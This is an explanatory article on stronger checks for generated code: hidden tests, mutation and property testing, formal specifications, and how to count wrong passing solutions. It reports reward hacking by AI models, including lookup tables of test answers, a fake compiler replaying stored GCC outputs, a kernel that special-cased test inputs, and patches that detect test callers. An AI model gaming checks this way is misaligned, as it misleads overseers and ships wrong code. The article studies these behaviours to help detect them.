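# Stronger checks on generated solutions: hidden tests, mutation testing, property-based testing and formal specifications

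## When does a solution only pass its check?

Programmers often run a language model in a loop, where the model writes a candidate solution and a computer checks it. If the candidate fails, the model tries again, usually with the error messages in its prompt. The loop stops when a candidate passes or when time or money runs out. This takes little human effort because nobody has to read the failed candidates, but the loop also accepts wrong code if it passes the check. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from software, where the check is normally a set of tests that anyone can rerun.

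A *check*, or verifier, is any automatic procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed solution. The *specification* states what a solution must do, usually in a few sentences of ordinary language. A check is only a substitute for the specification, which itself only approximates what somebody wanted. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) calls every verifier a proxy for human intent.

A check can pass a wrong solution (a *false accept*) or fail a correct one (a *false reject*).

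The *test oracle* is the part of a test that decides whether an output is right. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns "false" for 1900, someone or something still has to know that 1900 was not a leap year. For most real programs, the right answers take a lot of work to determine in advance. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines the two possible errors formally, using a ground truth G that always gives the right verdict. A test oracle D is *sound* if D(a) implies G(a), so that it never accepts a wrong output (a false accept), and *complete* if G(a) implies D(a), so that it never rejects a right one (a false reject). Nobody has G except in trivial cases, and Barr and colleagues hold that a test oracle cannot in general be both sound and complete.

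### The distinct numbers of a list

Take a small specification: return the distinct numbers of a list in ascending order. The programmer supplies three *visible tests*, meaning tests the solver can read or run while it works. The list `[3, 1, 2]` should give `[1, 2, 3]`, the list `[2, 2]` should give `[2]`, and the empty list should give the empty list. The oracle here just compares the output with the written answer. Three candidates in Python:

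```python
# sorts the distinct values
def distinct(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))

# looks up the three test answers
def distinct(xs):
    answers = {(3, 1, 2): [1, 2, 3], (2, 2): [2], (): []}
    return answers[tuple(xs)]

# removes duplicates and never sorts
def distinct(xs):
    return list(set(xs))
```

All three solutions pass all three tests, but only `sorted(set(xs))` is correct. The lookup table crashes on any list outside the tests. It is an example of *gaming*, which means passing a check by exploiting its gaps instead of attempting the task. Papers often call this reward hacking. `list(set(xs))` is an *honest error*, a real attempt that is wrong but happens to pass.

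The program happens to pass because of how CPython, the standard Python interpreter, stores small sets. A Python set holds each value once, and Python's documentation describes sets as unordered, but CPython's source code, which Hettinger maintains, determines the order in which values come out. The interpreter puts each value in a numbered slot, the value's hash modulo the number of slots, and reads the set back slot by slot. A small set has eight slots, and a small non-negative integer is its own hash, so 1, 2 and 3 land in slots 1, 2 and 3 and come out sorted. But 1000 is divisible by 8, which puts it in slot 0, ahead of 1, so `list(set([1000, 1]))` returns `[1000, 1]`. The list `[8, 1]` fails for the same reason. The longer list `[8, 1, 2, 3, 4]` comes out right, because the fifth distinct number makes CPython move the set to a table of 32 slots, where 8 has its own slot after 4. Testing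 longer lists of small numbers could therefore easily make a tester more confident in a wrong program.

People make this mistake too. In 2019 a user of Python's issue tracker seems to have taken the near-sorted output for deliberate sorting. Another contributor, josh.r (2019), replied with a counterexample, the set `{-5, -1, 13, 17}`, which printed as 17, -5, 13, -1.

The difference between gaming and honest error matters because different tests expose them. Any fresh input breaks the lookup table, but `[5, 4]` doesn't expose the missing sort in `list(set(xs))`, which correctly returns `[4, 5]`. To expose it, a tester needs an input whose slot order differs from its numerical order. *The Verification Horizon* makes a similar distinction between ordinary false accepts, which arise passively from tests that cover too little, and reward hacking, in which a model actively exploits leaked information,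 for instance by fetching the original fix from the internet. A model that copies the true fix has gamed the check without causing a false accept, because the code it submits is correct.

The same example can easily produce false rejects. The tests fail a program that returns the tuple `(1, 2, 3)` instead of the list `[1, 2, 3]`, even though it arguably meets the specification, which never mentions the type of the result. The Qwen Team found worse cases in real projects, including tests that hard-coded a typing error as the expected output.

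A bad oracle can cause both errors at once. Mughal and Bilal describe oracles that treat whatever the existing code does as correct. Suppose a programmer had generated the expected answers by running `list(set(xs))`. The expected answer for `[1000, 1]` would then be `[1000, 1]`, and the test would pass the wrong program and fail the correct one. Adding more inputs with answers generated the same way would not help. A test suite can miss a bug because it lacks an input that exposes it or because it has the wrong expected output for that input, and counting tests does not reveal the second problem.

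### Why a finite check leaks

A program can pass any finite list of tests by looking up the expected answers in a table and returning anything at all for other inputs. So no finite test suite excludes every wrong program when the possible inputs are unlimited.

A program can have a finite set of inputs and still have too many to test. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) considers a circuit in Dijkstra's university computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There were 2<sup>54</sup> possible multiplications, and each took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testers can therefore only sample, and whole classes of critical cases may go untried. Dijkstra concluded that program testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show ...". In his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972* he called testing "hopelessly inadequate"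 for showing that bugs are absent and recommended a convincing proof of correctness instead. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testing does prove a function correct when it has few enough inputs to test them all.

Replacing the tests with a program that analyses code does not remove the difficulty either. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A checker that always returns a verdict must therefore be wrong about some programs. A checker that requires a proof with each program avoids this limit because it can reject a correct program whose author cannot supply a proof.

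The loop makes these leaks more expensive than they look. Suppose each attempt has a fixed chance *r* of being right and passing, and a fixed chance *w* of being wrong and passing, independent of the attempts before it. The loop discards everything else and carries on, so the first candidate to pass is wrong with probability

*w* / (*r* + *w*).

Say *w* is 5%. On a task that the model gets right 20% of the time, one in five accepted solutions is wrong. On a hard task that it gets right 1% of the time, five in six are wrong, even though the check is the same. A single attempt at the hard task would fail the check 94% of the time, and the programmer would see that failure. A loop that runs until something passes discards those failures and returns a solution that is probably wrong.

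False rejects also raise the share of wrong solutions among those that pass. If the check rejects half of the right solutions, *r* on the easier task drops from 20% to 10% and that share rises from a fifth to a third, although the check passes no more wrong programs than before. The arithmetic is simplified, because a real model uses the error messages to revise its next attempt, which may bring it closer to the specification or only closer to the expected answers.

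### What program repair found first

Software researchers ran into these problems before language models could write usable code. In automatic program repair, a tool starts from a buggy program with a failing test and searches for a patch, a change to the code, that makes every test pass. The best-known tool, GenProg, used the same generate-and-test loop as language models, but with a cruder generator. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) describes how GenProg generated a population of random patches, scored each by the tests it passed, and recombined the better ones until a patch passed every test or time ran out.

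*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the published results for GenProg, whose developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs. The study found that GenProg had correctly fixed 2. It called a patch *plausible* if it produced the right outputs on all the test inputs, and assessed correctness separately. Only 110 of the 414 reported patches were even plausible. The rest had passed because of what the study calls weak proxies, tests that never checked the output. For one image library, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error.

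Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to removing one piece of functionality. Typically, only one test exercised the buggy feature, so the quickest way to pass was to delete the feature. Some patches removed security checks because the checks fired wrongly in one test and no test covered a case where they should fire. To illustrate the problem, the researchers built Kali, a tool that could only delete functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

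They also repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed each bad patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all plausible and all wrong. After they added two more tests, GenProg found no patches. The result is sobering, because a check can only filter what the generator proposes. On balance it still favours strong checks, since with an empty result the programmer at least knows that the bug is still there.

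Smith and colleagues measured the same failure with a second set of tests. They collected 998 buggy versions of six small programs from an introductory programming course. Each assignment had two independent test suites, one that the instructor wrote from the assignment and one that a tool generated from a model solution. The researchers let the repair tools use one suite and judged the patches by the other. Patches that passed the suite used for repair often failed the other one. The researchers called this *overfitting*, a term from machine learning.

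One student had written an almost-correct function for the median of three numbers. GenProg's patch made it pass all six generated tests, but also made it return 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8. The patched function passed 5 of the instructor's 7 tests, one fewer than the student's original. The generated tests did not expose the error because many of their inputs repeated a number, as in 0, 0, 1, and the faulty logic gave the right answer on those inputs. The students also overfitted to the tests when they fixed their own programs.

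A decade later, the phrase "plausible but incorrect" describes the output of language models. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which a model must fix real software issues and the project's own tests grade the result. One task, from the web framework Django, required the code to pass a database password to another program as an environment variable, which must be text. The project's test used only the password `'secret'`, which is already text. Twenty-five patches passed without converting the password to text, but they would break on a password stored as a number. Like `list(set(xs))`, they work on the tested values but can fail on others.

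Yu and his co-authors blame how the tests are written. A developer writes them to confirm one particular fix, not to separate right solutions from every wrong one. Qi and his co-authors had made a similar point about GenProg's tests, which may well suit human developers, who understand the program and want a correct patch, but not a search that aims only to pass them.

There are four main ways to make a check harder to satisfy wrongly:

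- *Hidden tests* grade the solution on inputs that the solver cannot see while it works.
- *Mutation testing* plants small deliberate faults in a correct program, so that testers can find and fill the gaps where no test fails.
- *Property-based testing* takes a general statement, such as "every number in the output is larger than the one before it", and tries it on many automatically generated inputs.
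- A *formal specification* states the requirement in logic, and a *proof checker* accepts the solution only with a proof, valid step by step, that it meets the requirement on every input the specification covers.

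## How many passing solutions are wrong, and how is that counted?

We can compare the four methods by their *wrong share*, the fraction of passing solutions that are wrong. This is the number that matters most to a programmer whose loop has just stopped.

### Working out the wrong share

Sort the candidates into correct solutions, honest errors and gaming. Write *n* for the number of candidates in a group and *p* for the fraction of them that pass. Then

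wrong share = (*n*<sub>honest</sub> *p*<sub>honest</sub> + *n*<sub>gaming</sub> *p*<sub>gaming</sub>) / (*n*<sub>correct</sub> *p*<sub>correct</sub> + *n*<sub>honest</sub> *p*<sub>honest</sub> + *n*<sub>gaming</sub> *p*<sub>gaming</sub>).

This is the earlier formula, *w* / (*r* + *w*), with the wrong solutions split into two groups, because a check can stop one group well and the other poorly.

Suppose a model writes 100 candidate solutions to a task, of which 60 are correct, 30 contain honest errors and 10 are gaming solutions, written only to pass the visible tests. The visible tests pass all 60 correct solutions, 9 of those with honest errors and all 10 gaming solutions. Of the 79 that pass, 19 are wrong, so the wrong share is 24% and the gaming share is 13%. A stronger check passes 59 correct solutions, 3 with honest errors and 1 gaming solution. It rejects one correct solution but lowers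 the wrong share to 4 in 63, about 6%.

Now keep both checks exactly as they are and give the model a harder task, on which 10 of its 100 candidates are correct, 50 are honest errors and 40 are gaming. If each group passes at the same rate as before, the results look like this:

| Task and check | Correct passing | Honest errors passing | Gaming passing | Wrong share | Gaming share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
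| Easier task, visible tests | 60 | 9 | 10 | 24% | 13% |
| Easier task, stronger check | 59 | 3 | 1 | 6% | 2% |
| Harder task, visible tests | 10 | 15 | 40 | 85% | 62% |
| Harder task, stronger check | 9.8 | 5 | 4 | 48% | 21% |

The stronger check still helps on the harder task, but about half the solutions that pass it are wrong, compared with about one in sixteen on the easier task. This share depends on the model and the tasks, so a figure for a check means little unless both are given.

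Retrying a task until a solution passes doesn't change the chance that the passing solution is wrong, as long as each attempt is independent of the last. Across many tasks, retrying raises the share of passing solutions that are wrong, because every hard task now ends with a passing solution, and passing solutions to hard tasks are more often wrong. With equal numbers of these easier and harder tasks and the stronger check, the share rises from 16% after one attempt per task to 27%.

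Published studies usually report related fractions. The *true positive rate*, or *recall*, is the fraction of correct solutions that pass. The *true negative rate* is the fraction of wrong solutions that fail. *Precision* is the fraction of passing solutions that are correct, so the fraction of passing solutions that are wrong is one minus the precision. The stronger check above has a recall of 98% and a true negative rate of 90% on both tasks, but its precision is 94% on one and 52% on the other.

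The same pattern appears with real tests. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write tests for 1,253 programming-contest problems, then used them to grade ten programs per problem from each of three language models. They checked which programs were correct by running official tests from the contest site AtCoder and submitting programs to the judge of another site, Codeforces. Averaged over four bands of difficulty, 21% of the passing programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, were wrong, compared with 7% for GPT-4o. The small model's share ranged from 5% on the easiest problems to 44% on the hardest, even though the same procedure produced all the tests.

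Better tests still made a large difference. When GPT-4o wrote small test inputs directly, 58% of the small model's passing programs were wrong. Adding inputs from generator programs, which can produce much larger cases, cut that to 35%. Adding inputs designed to break typical flawed solutions, such as slow brute-force searches, cut it to 21%. Recall fell only from 92.3% to 91.7%, and the procedure cost about 23 cents per problem in model fees. Part of the gain came from catching slow programs, since 30% of the wrong programs from the three models failed by running out of time, which small inputs never expose.

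Recall and the true negative rate do not depend on how many candidates are correct, which makes them better suited to comparing test suites. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computed both for each of 10,166 contest problems, using 1.72 million past submissions with known verdicts. It started from the existing CodeContests dataset, whose developers had produced many of the tests by randomly altering existing inputs. On more than 4,000 problems, the CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions and at least 90% of the wrong ones, so they would look excellent if judged only by the true negative rate.

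The two main causes were that only 67% of the generated inputs obeyed their own problem's rules, such as a graph having no cycles, and that the tests accepted just one answer where a problem allowed several. CodeContests+ used one model to write input generators, another to write programs that validate the inputs, and a third to write a custom answer checker for each problem. It counted the problems on which both rates cleared a given threshold. The largest version of the new suite had almost twice as many such problems as the original. The smallest had over 80% more, with about 25 tests per problem compared with the original's 101.

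Even the true negative rate depends partly on which wrong solutions are tested. In the worked example, the visible tests reject 53% of the wrong solutions on the easier task and 39% on the harder one, because more of the wrong solutions on the harder task game the tests. People wrote the CodeContests submissions for contests whose tests they mostly could not see, so the rates measured on those submissions are probably a poor guide to how well tests catch gaming.

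### Labelling solutions when there is no judge

Software projects have no equivalent of the contest-site judge, which gives a verdict on any program. To count wrong solutions in these projects, researchers have to label them by running a stronger test suite, comparing each solution with a reference solution they take as correct, or asking people to read the code. The count can differ severalfold depending on the method.

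Many of these measurements use SWE-bench, whose original version has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a real GitHub issue, usually a bug report or feature request, with the *pull request* that resolved it, a code change that a developer proposed and the project merged. The solver gets the issue text and the code from before the change, and has to write a patch. The grader then runs the test files that the pull request added or changed. At least one test must go from failing to passing, and others check that existing features still work. The benchmark's builders ran the tests before and after applying the original patch to confirm that they failed and then passed, according to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026). The original patch, often called the gold patch, serves as the reference solution.

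SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task subset of SWE-bench. OpenAI hired 93 developers to select it, mainly to drop tasks whose tests were too specific or had nothing to do with the issue. SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks in several programming languages. Its public set originally held 731 tasks. Its maintainers repaired or removed 480 of them for a second version, which they describe in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026).

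Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, applied all three kinds of labelling to the same 877 patches, which three coding tools had written and which had passed SWE-bench Verified. The official grader runs only the test files that the pull request changed, so they first ran every test the project's developers had written. Those tests rejected 7.8% of the patches. The true share of wrong patches is almost certainly higher, because the developers' tests catch only the mistakes that some developer wrote a test for.

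Next they compared the patches' behaviour. Their tool, PatchDiff, gives a language model the generated patch and the reference patch and asks for a test that passes on one and fails on the other. It found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. Treating all of these patches as wrong errs in the opposite direction, toward overcounting, because two correct programs can differ on inputs that the issue never mentions. Of the differing patches that the researchers read, only 5% lacked a change that the reference made. Far more made an extra change or implemented the same change differently.

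Finally, Wang and colleagues read 77 of the differing patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51. One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, where a faulty check rejected certain points because it treated ordinary coordinates as imaginary. The original developer corrected the check. The tool's patch switched it off in that situation, so points that really had imaginary coordinates were also accepted. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong. If every undecided patch were wrong too, the figure would be about 30%. They attribute part of the problem to vague issue statements, which make it hard for people as well as tests to judge a patch.

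So three ways of labelling one set of patches gave 8%, 30% and 11%.

Newly written tests may also be wrong. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model write tests to block known bad patches and ran each test on the reference patch first. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the reference patch. Studies therefore usually discard any new test that the reference fails. This removes plainly broken tests, but it keeps tests that require some detail only the reference happens to have. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues found such tests on 53 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when they strengthened its tests, and had to revise or remove them.

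Correcting a test suite can turn passes into failures and failures into passes. *CodeAssay* (2026), a benchmark of small programming tasks, audited its own tests and regraded 1,890 stored programs. The verdict changed for 170 of them (9%), with 83 going from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. The overall pass rate therefore barely changed.

### Two counts that disagree

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the approaches. A language model reads the task, the passing patch and the reference solution, then writes tests for requirements the patch may violate. The method keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it. A second model then removes tests for behavior the task doesn't require. On five benchmarks, this process rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts by recent frontier models. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE,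 a benchmark whose developers wrote the tasks and tests from scratch to avoid weak tests.

Rajan also examined DeepSWE, but found only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 passing ones from five leading models, or 0.9%. The two studies used different models and attempts, and Rajan left out tasks that already had a fix, but this hardly explains a gap of almost fiftyfold. Rajan ran each patch beside the reference solution, and 542 of them, or 40%, gave a different answer on at least one requirement stated in the instructions. That is close to TestJack's 43.5%. Two models then reviewed those differences independently and agreed that 47 patches were wrong. A stricter review of those 47 confirmed 12, judged 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. The studies seem to find differences from the reference at about the same rate, but to disagree about how many of them matter.

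Rajan presents the 0.9% as a lower bound. TestJack's figure may be too high, because its verdicts can depend heavily on how an ambiguous task is read. A cheaper variant of the method reuses a test found for one patch on all other patches for the same task. On three of the benchmarks, this variant rejected 1,863 attempts, compared with 1,265 for the careful version, which agreed with only 49% of the variant's rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to underspecified tasks. In both studies, models made the final judgements.

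The same narrowing appears in models' training data. Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and so entered the training data of a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. Of these, 61% behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 19% did so on an input that the issue describes. A model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. A second reviewer, which did not see the first one's verdicts, judged more of them wrong, and 10.5% were judged wrong by at least one of the two.

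### Tasks that accept a wrong patch

Rajan's main audit instead counts the tasks on which a wrong patch *can* pass. A language model received the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, and had to write patches that passed the tests without solving the issue. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (22.4%). One of its patches checked which functions had called it and skipped the fix only when called from the two test functions. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8% of the tasks, averaged over three runs, so the rate depends on the model writing the patches as well as on the tests. On R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding models, Sonnet 4 succeeded on between 2 and 4 of 16 usable tasks.

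An early version of the paper gave 28.6% instead of 22.4% for SWE-bench Verified because Rajan had counted every passing patch from the attacker. On three of the 14 tasks, the attacker had written only the correct fix. In a later run without the reference excerpt, 31% of the passing "exploits" from Sonnet 5.5 were copies of the reference patch. This may happen because the task is so simple that solving it is the shortest way to pass, or because the model has memorised the fix. Since an attacker can produce a correct fix, labelling solutions by their writer's intentions is unreliable.

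A task that accepts one bad patch may still receive mostly good ones, so these percentages don't measure the share of passing solutions that are wrong. How often a model finds the bad patch depends on how hard it searches. The audit does show how much opportunity a model has to pass with a bad patch if it searches for one.

### What maintainers accept

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 pull requests that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

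The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR treated the shortfall as noise in the procedure and divided the models' scores by 68%, so a 34% acceptance rate became 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the automated pass rate, and METR concluded that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

Half is far more than the 11% from Wang, Pradel and Liu, but the two figures measure different things. A maintainer can reject a patch because it breaks other code or fails to fix the issue, but also because it is verbose or ignores the project's conventions. If the specification is the issue text, only the functional failures count as false accepts, so the maintainers' verdict overcounts wrong solutions. It is still a better measure than any test of whether the patch was what the project wanted. The models got one attempt,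 whereas projects normally let human contributors revise after a maintainer's comments. The models in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

METR also looked for false rejects. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the automated grader, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. The sample is small, however, and OpenAI has found in its audits that tests from pull requests can be overly strict.

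### What stronger tests cost in correct solutions

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests to catch more wrong solutions can also reject correct ones. To clean up the CodeContests data, the researchers had a model write programs that generate new inputs for each problem, and kept a batch of inputs only if at least two trusted human solutions gave identical outputs on all of them. They measured the effect on a random sample of 300 problems, 257 of which had received new tests. On 81 of those 257, the original tests had passed more than 5% of the wrong solutions. On average, the added tests cut the fraction of wrong solutions that pass from 6.67% to 1.64%. The fraction of correct solutions that pass also fell, from 100% to 87.07%.

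The 100% is guaranteed because the researchers had already removed from the correct pool any solution that failed the original tests, so the count could only go down. Chambon and colleagues explain that a solution may fail a new test because the test is invalid, because the solution was wrong and the old tests missed it, or because the problem allows several answers and the test accepts only one. Some of the missing 13% may therefore be wrong solutions that the new tests correctly exposed, but we can't determine how many from the pass and fail counts alone.

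If the figures are taken at face value, the added tests still substantially reduce the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. That share falls from 6% to 2% if half of the candidates are correct, and from 38% to 14% if only one in ten is. In exchange, the loop needs about 15% more attempts for every correct solution it accepts.

That calculation assumes that every correct solution is equally likely to be rejected on each attempt. If the test accepts only one of several valid answers, a model that keeps producing a different one will never pass with a correct program. The loop can then stop only when it runs out of time or accepts a wrong program. Chambon and his co-authors therefore dropped any problem on which more than 25% of the correct solutions failed the stronger suite, or more than 5% of the wrong ones passed it. They warn that such filtering creates a bias of its own, because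 it can leave mostly easy problems whose original tests were already adequate.

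## What do hidden tests catch that visible tests miss?

The simplest way to strengthen a check is to hide some tests from the solver and run them only on the finished program. How much this catches depends on where the hidden tests come from. One common design randomly splits a single suite into visible and hidden tests. Another gives the solver tests that check one feature at a time and hides tests that combine those features.

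### Splitting one suite at random

Suppose a tester writes ten tests for the distinct-numbers function and hides three at random. The solver sees only the other seven, so the lookup table can hold only seven answers. It crashes on the first hidden list, so even a few hidden tests catch this kind of gaming.

The program `list(set(xs))` never sorts, but it happens to return small numbers in order, so it may well pass every test. If all ten lists contain only numbers from 0 to 7, it passes all ten tests, however they are split into visible and hidden. If one of the lists is `[1000, 1]`, the draw makes that list a hidden test three times in ten. The other seven times, the solver sees the failure while it works and can either add the missing sort or add a special case for that list.

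Hiding a random part of a test suite stops the solver from fitting its program to the whole suite, but it adds no new inputs, so the suite still misses the same bugs. A programmer who never looked at the tests would get the same result from ten visible tests as from seven visible and three hidden ones.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, found a case of this in a benchmark for GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. The benchmark compares a model's kernel with a reference on random inputs, all between 0 and 1. One task is ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged if it had exactly the same dimensions as the test input. That is the right answer for positive numbers, and because the kernel did no computation, it ran 374 times as fast as the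 reference. Holding back a random third of the inputs would not have exposed the shortcut, because all the inputs were positive.

The researchers instead used hidden tests with the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and the negative numbers exposed the shortcut. They deliberately kept the dimensions the same. GPT-5.5 had included a correct kernel for inputs of any other size, so hidden tests that varied only the size would have missed the problem.

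The scaled inputs caught honest errors too. Another of GPT-5.5's kernels computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which subtracts two nearly equal numbers and can lose most of its precision. The kernel was accurate enough on the original inputs but failed on both the larger and smaller ones. Across the seven models in the study, 35 of the 250 problems had at least one kernel that passed the original test but failed a hidden version of it.

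### Hidden tests that combine features

The specification of the distinct-numbers function has two parts: remove the duplicates and sort what is left. The visible tests check the sorting on `[3, 1, 2]` and the duplicates on `[2, 2]`. The following program passes both, and the empty list as well:

```python
def distinct(xs):
    if len(set(xs)) < len(xs):           # there are duplicates
        return list(dict.fromkeys(xs))   # drop them, keep the order
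    return sorted(xs)
```

The program should sort every list and remove its duplicates, but it sorts only lists that have no duplicates. It removes duplicates from the others without sorting them, so it returns `[3, 1]` for `[3, 1, 3]` instead of `[1, 3]`. It would still pass if a tester added a hundred more visible tests that need only sorting or only removing duplicates, or hid half of them at random. A hidden test exposes the bug only if its list needs both.

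*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 programming tasks built on this principle. They range from a parser for the JSON data format, whose reference solution has about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The solver gets a specification in ordinary language, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, each for a single feature. An average of 93 more tests per task stay hidden and combine the features. In the database task, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, and a hidden test uses a query that does all three. The specification includes a warning that users will combine features, and the reference solution passes both sets of tests.

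For each program, the researchers computed a *reward hacking gap*:

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

In one experiment, coding agents (language models that can edit files and run commands) ran inside an outer loop that repeatedly prompted them to improve their solutions. The models included GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, both current in early 2026. Nearly all of them scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the average gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search methods tested.

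The gap tended to be larger on larger tasks. On tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 points, and on those above 25,000 lines it reached 100. The 90th percentile, the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size (28 in the paper's abstract). Code size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of features, and so faster than a suite that tests them one by one. That would also explain why the trend is loose, because some large programs split into independent parts.

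In one run, OpenAI's Codex was asked to write a C compiler. It first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it compiled the visible test programs with GCC, a standard compiler already on the machine, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The new "compiler" looked up each program in the table and reproduced the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The outer loop's search method built on the candidate with the best visible score, so it chose the lookup table over the genuine compiler.

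Such deliberate exploits were rare. When the researchers read the generated programs, they mostly found missed edge cases and features that worked only in isolation. One database program had separate code for joining, grouping and filtering, and these parts shared no record of which columns a joined table contained. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. This was an unintentional error, like the `distinct` function above. The name "reward hacking gap" is therefore misleading, because the gap includes both gaming and ordinary mistakes, and most of it comes from the mistakes.

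More searching did not reliably close the gap, and in the worst cases the gap often grew. The researchers also tried adding combined tests to the visible set while keeping the hidden set fixed. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly moved on several other tasks. They conclude that extra visible tests help when the agent could already build the combination but had no incentive to, and may backfire when the combination is too hard for it.

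*SpecBench* also tested a compiler that was not built for the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the 186,000-line program against GCC's "torture" suite of more than 900 C programs, and the compiler passed the whole suite. It passed 97.8% of *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 hidden ones. Nearly all of the failures were on programs that a C compiler should reject, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The compiler accepted them because the torture suite contains only valid programs and so never penalises a compiler for accepting invalid ones.

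The 83.3% probably overstates the compiler's performance, since 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from the same torture suite. If the compiler passed all of those, as it had before, it passed about 66% of the other 149 and must have accepted close to 50 of the 61 invalid programs. Combining features would not have revealed this weakness. The tester had to think of a category of input, invalid programs, that the earlier tests left out.

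Real use is another source of hidden tests. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes an AI-agent-written version of make, a standard tool for building software. It passed every test the agents had generated, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. Building real software with it exposed several missing features, which took about another week to implement and debug.

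### Why the gap is not a wrong share

The gap counts failed tests, whereas the wrong share counts wrong programs. Suppose ten programs pass every visible test. If each fails one hidden test in a hundred, the average gap is one point and the wrong share is 100%. If nine are perfect and the tenth is a lookup table that fails every hidden test, the average gap is ten points and the wrong share is 10%. A program that does nothing fails both sets of tests, so its gap is zero, as happened with some programs for the C compiler task.

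The gap also includes programs that a loop requiring a 100% pass rate on visible tests would reject. The lookup-table compiler passed 97% of its visible tests, so such a loop would have rejected it, at least until the agent added the missing entries.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring what share of the patches that pass visible tests are wrong. For each of 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, one tool wrote a patch and another wrote a visible test from the issue text, both using the same language model. The project's own tests stayed hidden. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, 229 patches passed the visible test, and 50 of these (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. With the older GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33%) failed them.

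They then added a loop. Whenever a patch failed its visible test, the model saw the test and the error messages and could revise the patch or the test up to 15 times. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the loop produced 22 more patches that passed their visible tests, but 14 of these (64%) failed the hidden tests. Among the patches that passed without the loop, 22% failed the hidden tests, so the loop raised the overall share to 25.5%. We would expect this increase from the retry arithmetic, since the loop runs only on tasks that the model found hard.

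One of the patches was supposed to make Django show a stored value as JSON text. The loop's revised patch did this for the value in the visible test. For a value that JSON can't represent, it showed a blank, but the hidden test expected ordinary Python text. The issue's one example doesn't cover such values, and a reasonable developer might not have guessed the expected answer. Some of the 21.8% may therefore reflect hidden tests that require more than the issue specifies.

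### How much a random split removes

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) measured the random split directly. The study used 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a public collection of programming-contest tasks, and held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. The agents didn't know about the hidden tests. They had ten minutes per problem and could read, edit and run everything in their folder, including the visible tests. A person then reviewed each solution that an automatic detector flagged.

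On nine of the problems, the tests were faulty or accepted only one of several right answers, and the researchers analysed these separately. On the remaining 145, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, passed the visible tests 70 times. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these counts:

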